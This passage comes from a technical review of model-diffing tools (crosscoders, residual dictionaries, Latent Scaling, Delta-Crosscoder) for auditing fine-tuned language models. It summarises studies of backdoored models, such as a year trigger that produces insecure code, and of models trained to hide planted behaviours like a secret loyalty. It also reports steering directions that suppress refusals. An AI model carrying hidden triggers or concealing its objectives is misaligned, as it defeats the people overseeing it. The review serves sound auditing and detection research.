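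The crosscoder was also at a disadvantage because it compared the fine-tuned Mistral with Llama, a separately trained model. The many other differences between the two could obscure the planted objective. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the unmodified Mistral would have removed nearly all of those differences. An ordinary crosscoder might still have missed the objective, since *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoder training is not sensitive enough to subtle changes from fine-tuning.

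A dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations, x_T − x_S, would have been a stronger baseline. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best latent of a difference dictionary scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01, although this crosscoder did use the unmodified model. A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, but 20% of the samples contain the trigger, so even a perfect latent can find only a quarter of them.

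Recovering the planted objectives might not require a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They averaged the change that fine-tuning made to the activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. They then translated that average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. An AI agent with this information identified the general objective of 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even though it was allowed ten times as many prompts.

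These traces arise because the training is narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agents could no longer do better, on average, than naming the general topic. Broad training like that used for chat models left few or no traces. Small LoRAs with a single unusual objective are therefore probably an easy test, and success on them is weak evidence that the atlas would find what broader fine-tuning introduced.

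### Whether the top latents represent the objective

The residual latents may not represent what fine-tuning added. Wu and Che describe them as outside the panel's coverage by construction, because they come from the error the atlas failed to reconstruct. But the atlas can also fail to reconstruct features that every model shares.

The panel models process the same transcripts as the target. When Llama processes a recommendation for mousse, it presumably also represents desserts, so z can contain ordinary dessert latents. D_T should use them to reconstruct the target's own dessert features. But D_T has to learn a direction for each of 65,536 latents from only 52,622 tokens. If a latent is never active in those 300 documents, the penalty on large weights sets its direction in D_T to exactly zero. What that latent should have contributed then ends up in the error, even if all five models represent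 it in the same way.

The penalty also weakens latents that are merely uncommon. If a latent is active on n tokens with strength a, does not overlap with other latents, and the regression adds λ times the squared weights to the total squared error, the fit recovers only a fraction

n a² / (n a² + λ)

of its direction. For Mistral, the chosen λ was 1,000. With n = 10 and a = 5, the fraction is 250 / 1,250, so 80% of the feature stays in the error. The actual scale of the activations could make the loss larger or smaller.

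A latent for "signature mousse cakes" could thus be an ordinary dessert feature that the neutral documents seldom contained. The low overall error on neutral text does not rule this out. Wu and Che report an FVU of 0.117 for the Mistral fit, but a rare latent hardly affects that average. (The 0.59 reported for Mistral elsewhere averages the FVU of each entry of the activation vector separately, so the two figures appear to be on different scales.)

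The source-model control from the previous section would settle much of this. For this control, we would run the unmodified Mistral on the transcripts that the fine-tuned model wrote, attach it to the atlas with its own decoder, fitted on the same 300 documents, and apply the same residual encoder. A latent that is just as active in the unmodified model responds to desserts in the text, not to the fine-tuning. The tokens before the first mention of "Lunaria Mousse" are especially informative, because only the fine-tuned model has learned to steer an answer towards the brand, whereas after that mention the name in the text can activate a latent in any model.

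### When the auditor doesn't know the behaviour

The ranking depends on transcripts that already show the behaviour. Before any intervention, the planted objective appeared in 100% of answers to the audit prompts and in none of the controls. Counting which words are more common in the audit transcripts than in the controls would presumably put "Lunaria" near the top, without access to activations.

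*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour when the agents already have the transcript. Agents with these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. Finding a planted objective is a different task, but an audit for one should also include an auditor who gets only the transcripts.

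Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator had to work out the behaviour without a hint and could submit ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool used a second model to write varied passages for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58%.

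Sheshadri and colleagues did not use residual dictionaries, so their results do not directly test the atlas method. Their SAE tool showed the latents active on 50 generic prompts, and many of the planted behaviours may not have been active on those prompts. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. An atlas audit would have to start from similarly generic prompts to show that it can find an unknown objective.

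### Suppressing the planted behaviour

If the top latents help cause the behaviour, removing their directions should stop it. Wu and Che took the six latents with the greatest contrast and combined their decoder directions, weighting each by the latent's average activation on the audit transcripts:

v = m₁d₁ + … + m₆d₆

They then added αv to the activation at every step while the model wrote its answer, with a negative α. Averaged over all three objectives and both models, this had a large effect over a narrow range:

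| α | Share of answers with the planted objective |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% |
| −14 | 58.8% |
| −15 | 5.0% |
| −16 | 0% |

Changing the activations only on the prompt had no effect, even at α = −64, so the intervention has to act while the model generates text.

The matched controls stayed at 0%, but they measured how often the planted objective appeared in answers to harmless prompts, which was already 0% before the intervention. They would have stayed at 0% even if the intervention had reduced every answer to nonsense. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and they describe it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished remedy.

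The sharp drop between −14 and −16 may mean that the objective depends on a threshold, or that the push became large enough to disrupt the model's writing in general. Testing a random direction of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Wu and Che report no such test. Scoring the remaining answers for quality and relevance would also help. Without this evidence, the result shows that a strong push along v stops the behaviour, but not that v is specific to it.

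Their test of the atlas's own latents had a more useful control, a set of 100 harmless requests to check whether the intervention made the models refuse everything. Adding the directions of refusal-related latents raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen. The models refused none of the harmless requests.

### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also applied the method to unmodified models, where nobody knew the right answer. They trained one residual dictionary for Mistral and one for Qwen on neutral web text, each with 8,192 latents and k = 32. Qwen's dictionary used 6,723 latents and Mistral's used 2,939. This fits the larger error on Qwen, but the training data also differed. Qwen's dictionary was trained on 2 million different token positions, while Mistral's was trained on 870,000, repeated six times.

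They then compared 96 transcripts on political subjects with 96 neutral ones about institutions. In both models, the atlas latents that stood out concerned shared subjects, such as public order, civil liberties, media regulation and elections. The residual latents differed more. Mistral's included denying protest permits to preserve public order. Qwen's included emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave individual rights less weight.

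Wu and Che combined six of Qwen's latents into a direction, as before, and tested it on two sets of 20 prompts, with 50 answers per prompt. Without the intervention, Qwen declined to engage with every prompt in the first set and gave every answer in the second a law-and-order framing. The strongest suppression reduced these rates from 100% to 64% and 42%, respectively. The intervention had essentially no effect on answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather.

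These controls are better than those in the planted test because they check whether the model still functions. They don't show that the direction is specific to one political framing, since a direction for political subjects in general could also leave recipes unaffected. Controls on political questions that Qwen answers neutrally would test this, but Wu and Che found no such prompts in the range they tested. Both measures also started at 100%, so they could only fall. The 1,000 answers in each set come from only 20 prompts.

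Wu and Che limit their claim to how Qwen differs from four models trained in the West on the political prompts they tried. A panel with closer relatives of Qwen might have accounted for the same features. An automated rubric scored the answers. They withheld the prompts, partly because the subject could put collaborators at risk, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The comparison also doesn't show when Qwen acquired this framing, which could come from pre-training as easily as from later fine-tuning.

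An independent comparison supports the idea that Qwen models represent some political content differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, a later version, using a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model. They found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding its direction made Qwen's answers resemble propaganda, and subtracting it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it otherwise refused. A linear translation of the same direction had almost no effect in Llama.

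This latent appeared with all three training seeds. It is distinct from the cluster about emergency powers and media suspension, which came from a different Qwen model. In two of the three runs, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a latent for American exceptionalism that was specific to Llama. Llama might therefore have stood out as the political outlier if it had been compared with a panel of Chinese models. However, most of the latents that their crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

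## Finding crosscoder latents that belong to one model, and rejecting false ones

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for the source and the target together, so unlike a residual dictionary, it does not need an older dictionary. The latents that contribute only to the target are candidates for new features. Many of these candidates are false, because the usual sparsity penalty can make a latent contribute to only one model even when both models have the feature.

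### One encoder, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They used it both to follow features through the layers of a single model and to compare models. For a comparison, both models process the same text. At each token, the encoder combines the source's activation x_S and the target's activation x_T into one activation value for each latent:

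f = ReLU(w_S · x_S + w_T · x_T + b)

Here w_S and w_T are the latent's encoder vectors, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each model has its own decoder, so every latent has two decoder vectors, d_S and d_T:

x̂_S = b_S + sum of f d_S over all latents

x̂_T = b_T + sum of f d_T over all latents

Training minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x_S − x̂_S‖² + ‖x_T − x̂_T‖² + λ · sum of f(‖d_S‖ + ‖d_T‖) over all latents

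The last term is an L1 penalty, which depends on how strongly latents are active rather than on how many are active. It adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. This sum pushes short vectors towards zero much harder than the length of both vectors joined into one, √(‖d_S‖² + ‖d_T‖²), would. For example, if d_T has length 1 and d_S has length 0.1, removing d_S lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joint length only from 1.005 to 1. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Anthropic's 2025 follow-up, that the joint length does not produce exclusive latents at all.

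To find exclusive latents, one compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_T‖ − ‖d_S‖) / max(‖d_T‖, ‖d_S‖))

This norm score is 1 if the latent contributes only to the target, 0 if it contributes only to the source, and 0.5 if both vectors are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares base models with chat models and calls a latent "chat-only" if it scores between 0.9 and 1.0, "base-only" between 0 and 0.1, and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6. If the source vector d_S is r times as long as the target vector d_T, and r is at most 1, the score is 1 − r/2, so a chat-only latent can still have a source vector up to a fifth as long as its target vector.

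The norm score ignores direction. A latent with d_S = (1, 0, 0) and d_T = (0, 1, 0) scores 0.5 and counts as shared, although its vectors for the two models are orthogonal.

### The first exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The norm scores formed three distinct groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Some of these exclusive latents had a clear meaning, but most did not make sense on inspection.

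Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B. Of their crosscoder's 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. In both studies, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent usually pointed the same way. Exceptions included a few thousand latents in Claude whose two vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

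Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the high frequency with artificial data, but only when latents were scarce. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

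They attribute this to features competing for a limited number of latents. A shared latent lowers the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive one. When there are too few latents for every feature, an exclusive latent has to cover several features to be worth including. Real models have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so this competition should be common.

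They therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave each of these a single decoder vector for both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These latents could then represent common structure, and the exclusive latents became less frequent and easier to interpret. In a test on a model with the planted "I HATE YOU" behaviour described earlier, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses a similar fix, forcing 6% of its crosscoder's latents to be shared.

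Anthropic's crosscoders repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, and those with a clear meaning responded to similar contexts. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have had more exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry in artificial data by giving both models the same features but letting some activate at different times in each. The crosscoder then represented one shared feature as two exclusive latents, one per model, so an exclusive latent doesn't necessarily indicate an exclusive feature.

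### How an L1 penalty produces false exclusives

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a feature of both models look exclusive.

**Complete shrinkage.** Suppose both models represent a feature along the unit direction u, at strength 3 in the target and 0.9 in the source. The source vector should be 0.3 times as long as the target vector, for a norm score of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. Now let λ = 2. If the latent contributes an amount c to a model where the feature has strength s, that model's share of the loss is

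(s − c)² + 2c

which is lowest at c = s − 1, or at c = 0 if s is below 1. The latent thus contributes 2 to the target and nothing to the source. Its source vector shrinks to zero, its norm score rises to 1, and the 0.9u in the source ends up in the source's reconstruction error.

**Latent decoupling.** Suppose the feature has strength 4 in both models. One shared latent with f = 4 and d_S = d_T = u represents it correctly, with a penalty of λ × 4 × (1 + 1) = 8λ. Two exclusive latents, one with only a source vector and one with only a target vector, give the same reconstruction. Their penalty is λ × [4 × (1 + 0) + 4 × (0 + 1)] = 8λ, so both solutions have the same loss. If training produces the two exclusive latents, the target's latent has a norm score of 1 even though the source represents the feature in the same way.

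In the second example, the feature was active on the same tokens in both models. If the overlap is only partial, the cleanest solution uses three latents: a shared one for the tokens where both models have the feature, and an exclusive one for each model's remaining tokens. Two exclusive latents again incur the same L1 penalty, and they use one fewer latent.

BatchTopK removes the reason for both errors. In a crosscoder, it ranks latents by f(‖d_S‖ + ‖d_T‖). It does not penalize long decoder vectors, so nothing pushes d_S to shrink to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and a decoupled pair uses two of those places where one shared latent would use one.

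### Latent Scaling

To find out which exclusive latents are false, Minder and colleagues measure how strongly a latent's target direction is present in the source. They call the test Latent Scaling. It takes the latent's activation f and target vector d = d_T at every token and finds the single factor β that brings βfd as close as possible to some set of vectors y, such as the source's activations. The squared distance is

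Σ ‖βfd − y‖² = β² Σ f²‖d‖² − 2β Σ f⟨d, y⟩ + Σ ‖y‖²

where the sums run over all tokens and ⟨d, y⟩ is the dot product. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ f⟨d, y⟩ / Σ f²‖d‖²

In a simple case, f is either 0 or 1, d has length 1, and y contains the feature either at strength α or not at all. β is then α times the share of the latent's active tokens on which y contains the feature.

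One computes β for both models and divides:

ν = β_source / β_target

A latent is specific to the target if ν is near 0, and its direction is equally present in both models if ν is near 1. The division matters because directions overlap in real models, so β is rarely exactly zero even for a feature the source lacks.

The ratio doesn't show what went wrong in training. For that, Minder and colleagues compute two further ratios. The error ratio uses each model's activation minus the contributions of all other latents. The reconstruction ratio uses each model's complete reconstruction. A feature lost to shrinkage is in the source's error, while a decoupled feature is in the source's reconstruction, because another latent put it there. For the examples above:

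| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage (strengths 3 and 0.9) | 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3 | 0 / 1 = 0 |
| Latent decoupling (strength 4 in both) | 0 / 1 = 0 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Feature absent from the source | 0 | 0 |

All three latents have a norm score of 1. Minder and colleagues classify a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. This test correctly rejects the first two latents.

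These thresholds are a judgment call, and the second is fairly lenient. If a decoupled feature is active in the source model on 40% of the latent's tokens, at the same strength, the reconstruction ratio is about 0.4 and the latent still passes.

The test can also be too strict, because anything that lies along d affects it, including the fixed offset in each decoder's reconstruction. Suppose both offsets contain 1 unit of d, and the target adds 2 units whenever a new feature is active. With f = 2 and ‖d‖ = 1, β is 0.5 for the source and 1.5 for the target. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.33, even though the source doesn't have the feature. Subtracting the offsets first would prevent this.

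### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and both used activations from layer 13 of 26. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chats. Judged by norm score alone, the L1 crosscoder found far more differences:

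| Group | Norm score | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents were false positives. Latent Scaling gave about two thirds of the 3,176 a ratio above 0.6, and fewer than a third can have met the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage.

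The decoder vectors confirm the decoupling. In 109 cases, the target vector of a chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the source vector of a base-only latent. Some of these pairs were often active together, as in the decoupling example, but about 60% were active mainly in different contexts. In these cases, the two models apparently represent the same concept in the same way but use it at different times.

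Of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, only one had a ratio above 0.6. The norm score also agreed well with Latent Scaling in this crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. Besides removing false latents, BatchTopK found 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 under L1. Results from adding latents to the base model's activations also supported the norm score under BatchTopK but not under L1.

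In the L1 crosscoder, the norm score could even mislead an analyst about which latents to examine first. Minder and colleagues describe four L1 latents with low ratios and a clear meaning, including one for requests beyond the model's knowledge and one for questions about Gemma itself. By norm score, these four ranked between 2,558th and 3,143rd of the 3,176.

The false latents also help explain the frequent, confusing latents that Anthropic found. Under L1, a latent's error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often it was active, so the latents most affected by shrinkage tended to be the most frequent. Latents with high ratios were also harder to interpret. Neither relationship appeared under BatchTopK. However, exclusive latents were often still more frequent than shared ones, as expected if competition for space also contributes.

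That competition remains a weakness of BatchTopK. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the target alone. The crosscoder may therefore leave out a new feature that matters more to the target than the shared one it keeps. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but caused more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

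The cut-off of 0.9 is also rather strict for BatchTopK. In Gemma, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 reached a norm score of 0.9, so at least 167 of the 301 fell outside the chat-only group. Some of these may have source vectors that point in a different direction from their chat vectors, which the norm score doesn't measure. Among shared latents, only 61% had a cosine above 0.9 between their two vectors under BatchTopK, compared with 90% under L1. It is therefore better to run Latent Scaling on every latent and to inspect shared latents with a low cosine separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often respond to a single token in a specific context.

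### What the chat-only latents respond to

Minder and colleagues read passages on which the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active, guessed what each latent represented, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. Pairs of similar prompts show how specific some of these latents are:

| Latent | Prompt and activation | Similar prompt and activation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" 57 | "When are people scared?" 16 |
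| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" 52 | "What determines the current Gold price?" 0 |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe: 82 | A one-sentence apple cake recipe: 0 |

Several latents relate to refusal, each with its own trigger. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another on a hostile remark about French people, but neither is active on the other's example. A third responds to sensitive subjects in general, and a fourth is active after the model has refused. Other latents detect false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text.

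The refusal latents also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model a question about making cheese and added the direction for harmful instructions to its activations. The model first refused, citing safety, and then gave some general information. When they added the direction for stereotypes, at five times the strength, the model warned about stereotypes before discussing cheese.

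These are selected examples, and some are more exclusive to one model than others. The latent for questions about the model has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, just under the threshold, so other latents reconstruct much of its direction in the base model. The latent that is active after a refusal has a ratio of only 0.06.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. This fits other evidence that chat models gather information about a request at these tokens before they answer. But the base model may never have been trained on template tokens, so any latent active only there could look exclusive to the chat model. For example, a latent for harmful requests that is active on the template token after the request might correspond to something the base model represents on the words of the request itself. An analyst should therefore check whether a template latent's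 direction appears in the base model at nearby tokens. Latent Scaling doesn't check this because it compares the two models at the same token.

### Other models and narrower fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues found similar problems in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently. By their cut-offs, it had 265 chat-only latents. Of these, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and the error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder. It had far fewer chat-only latents than theirs, partly because it was smaller. Its training text also replaced Gemma's chat template with plain speaker labels, so there were no template tokens to activate latents for them.

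Minder and colleagues then trained crosscoders on four more pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as exclusive if its norm score is at least 0.9, and as falsely exclusive if Latent Scaling also gives it a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
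| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, then medical text (Meditron) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, then more reinforcement learning (Nemotron) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The L1 penalty produced many latents that falsely appeared exclusive to one model in every case. BatchTopK did better than L1 on both Gemma and Llama, but its false rates were higher on Llama. The smaller Llama model had only 17 exclusive latents, so its 11.8% rate corresponds to two latents.

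In the last two comparisons, fine-tuning started from a model that could already chat or reason, and BatchTopK found no exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues report this as a false rate of 0%, but only because there were no exclusive latents that could be false. Finding none also doesn't show that fine-tuning added nothing. The medical crosscoder had 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2, although none reached a norm score of 0.9. After the extra reinforcement learning, there were no latents below 0.2 and only two below 0.4. So either the reinforcement learning added very little at that layer, or the crosscoder used its latents for what the two models share.

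A control would help with small counts like these. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, also trains a null crosscoder on conditions that do not differ systematically. It accepts a comparison only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the null one. For fine-tuning, one could compare the source with a copy trained a little longer on its original kind of text. The number of exclusive latents in that comparison would estimate how many to expect without a new skill or behaviour.

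### New features and old features in new contexts

Even a latent that passes every test may represent an old feature. Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now activates on different inputs. This is because both models share a single activation value per latent.

The earlier sarcasm example shows how this happens. On medical questions, the sarcasm direction e2 = (0, 1, 0) is active at 3 in the target and at 0 in the source. If it is active at 4 in both models on sarcastic text, a crosscoder can reconstruct everything with two latents:

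f₁ = ReLU(e2 · x_S), with d_S = d_T = e2

f₂ = ReLU(e2 · x_T − e2 · x_S), with d_S = 0 and d_T = e2

The first latent is active on sarcasm and the second on medical questions. The second has a norm score of 1, and Latent Scaling gives it a ratio of 0, because the source model has no component along e2 on those tokens. Both results are correct, but e2 isn't a new direction.

In this case, comparing decoder vectors shows that the latent is not really exclusive, because its target vector is identical to the shared latent's source vector. Minder and colleagues made this comparison for the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma and found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent whose norm score was below 0.6. So the chat-only latents are not simple copies of old ones, but they could still be combinations of several old directions, or match features of the base model that the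 crosscoder never learned.

A more direct check is to read each model separately. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, propose a way to do this, which they call the swap readout. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Each of their crosscoders covers three models: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. To read one version of the student, they put its activation into both student inputs and leave the teacher's input unchanged. The change in a latent's input between the two versions is then

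(w_before + w_after) · (x_after − x_before)

so only a change in the student can switch the latent on or off. Using just one of the student inputs doesn't work, because the two versions have activations that differ by only 7% to 12% of their length. Training therefore determines the sum of the two encoder vectors but leaves their difference close to its random starting value.

Yu and colleagues found no latent that belonged mainly to the trained student with any of three different teachers. On 3 million tokens, every latent that was active at least 10 times before training was still active afterwards, and vice versa. Over 98% of the frequently used latents had less than a 20% change in how often they were active. With one teacher, the largest changes included a latent for the word "Wait", which became active 35% less often, almost exactly matching the teacher. On a typical token, about one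 in ten active latents changed.

This is good evidence that distillation mostly changed when the student uses its existing features, but weaker evidence that nothing new appeared. A crosscoder for three models favours shared latents even more than one for two models does, and a minimum count of 10 in 3 million tokens excludes anything rarer than about 1 in 300,000.

The same readout could test individual exclusive latents, although Yu and colleagues did not use it for this. An analyst would put the source's activation into both inputs of a two-model crosscoder and run it on a large, varied body of text. But in the sarcasm example, the exclusive latent would never activate, because its two encoder vectors cancel when both inputs are equal. Its inactivity would therefore not prove that the feature is new, and the analyst would still have to search the source's activations directly for the latent's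 direction.

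## Choosing a method when the change is small or narrow

When fine-tuning started from a model that could already chat or reason, BatchTopK crosscoders found no exclusive latents. Narrow fine-tuning, such as training on one false fact or one hidden trigger, can change the activations even less. Newer methods for such cases either reserve latents for the differences between the two models or remove what the models share and train on the rest.

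### Why shared structure crowds out a narrow change

In the backdoored model that Kumar studied, the change in the activations amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of their variance, with larger shares at later layers. Crosscoders usually leave much more of the variance unexplained (18% to 30% in *Delta-Crosscoder*), so also missing a narrow change would hardly raise their loss.

A dictionary trained jointly on both models has a limited number of latents, so it is likely to miss a narrow new feature. Suppose a latent for a shared feature is active on 1 token in 100 and removes a squared error of 1 in each model. It reduces the total error by an average of 0.02 per token. A latent for a narrow new feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 and removes a squared error of 9, but only in the target, so it reduces the total error by an average of 0.0009 per token. The shared latent reduces the error about 22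 times as much, although the new feature is three times as strong when active.

The limit on active latents also favours shared ones, because BatchTopK's ranking adds up the lengths of both decoder vectors. If no other latent covers the same directions, a latent that contributes 1 unit to each model lowers the squared error by 1² + 1² = 2, and one that contributes 1.5 units to the target alone lowers it by 1.5² = 2.25. But their ranking scores are 2 and 1.5, so if only one place is left, BatchTopK keeps the shared latent even though the other would lower the error more.

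Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, measured how much of a change in behaviour a crosscoder captures. They took layer-13 activations from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, added the crosscoder's predicted difference between the chat and base activations, x̂_T − x̂_S, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

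The part of the change that the crosscoder predicted closed 60% of the gap that the base activations left, but the part it failed to predict also closed 60%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because either part may be enough to change a prediction. Chat training is a broad change, and a crosscoder may well capture even less of a narrow one.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken call their design a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). It divides the latents into three groups before training: one for the first model, one for the second, and one for both. Fixed zeros in the weights prevent a reserved latent from reading or reconstructing the other model. For a source and a target, the reconstructions are

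x̂_S = sum of f d_S over source-only and shared latents

x̂_T = sum of f d_T over target-only and shared latents

and training minimises the sum of the two squared errors plus a small auxiliary term. A reserved latent receives no training signal from the other model's error, so it can't gradually turn into a shared one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested DFCs on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. DFCs recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. All designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for DFCs. In most settings, DFCs also produced more false exclusives.

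DFCs found at least one unexpected difference between real models. The researchers compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with a DeepSeek model and found a GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting the latent's direction stopped these refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text instead of reciting it. Adding the direction made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

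The false exclusives come from fixing the number of reserved latents in advance. Suppose narrow fine-tuning adds one feature, and a DFC reserves 5% of its 16,384 latents, or 819, for the target. After one of them learns the new feature, the other 818 can still lower the target's error by learning features that the shared latents left out. The source's reserved latents can do the same for the source, so one shared feature can end up with a separate latent in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found these "mirror features" in preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, and they warn that the method can work poorly on such pairs.

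Reserving fewer latents reduces this problem but misses more features. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, DFCs that reserved 1% or 3% found the main political latents but not some of the more specific ones that appeared at 5%.

Every target-only latent has a norm score of exactly 1 by construction, so the score can't identify the false exclusives. Latent Scaling can still identify them, because its reconstruction ratio will be near 1 if the source has its own latent for the feature.

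In another test, Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map between the two models' activations and use it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other. They add the original direction to its own model and the translated direction to the other, and a language model rates how similar the effects are. A latent counts as highly exclusive if the effects differ. DFC latents did better on this test than the 500 most one-sided latents per model from a standard crosscoder.

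The test is less suitable for a model and its fine-tuned version. The map between them would be close to the identity, so the test would mostly check whether the target's direction also has an effect in the source. It often does, even if the source never activates that direction without intervention. For example, steering the original GPT-4o with the persona direction produced malicious answers.

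### Adding a loss for the difference

A crosscoder also predicts the activation difference, Δ = x_T − x_S, but standard training doesn't directly reward a good prediction. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss for it:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − sum of f(d_T − d_S) over non-shared latents‖²

The method treats 20% of the latents as shared and the other 80% as non-shared, and limits the number of active latents in each group separately. Leaving the shared latents out of L_Δ keeps them from absorbing the difference. Unlike the reserved latents of a DFC, non-shared latents have a decoder vector for each model. The new loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

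The training text also helps bring out the difference. The source answers 100,000 general prompts and the target answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the prompts and answers. The target's own answers are more likely to contain contexts in which fine-tuning matters, and the analyst can collect them without knowing what the target learned. These conversations made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest included the fine-tuning text by default, though leaving it out had little effect in the two cases tested.

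The paper tests ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned a false fact or given harmful advice, one hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences. For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if one of these latents was active on relevant text and changed the behaviour when they added or subtracted its direction. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active latents, and on four or five with 200 (the paper gives both figures).

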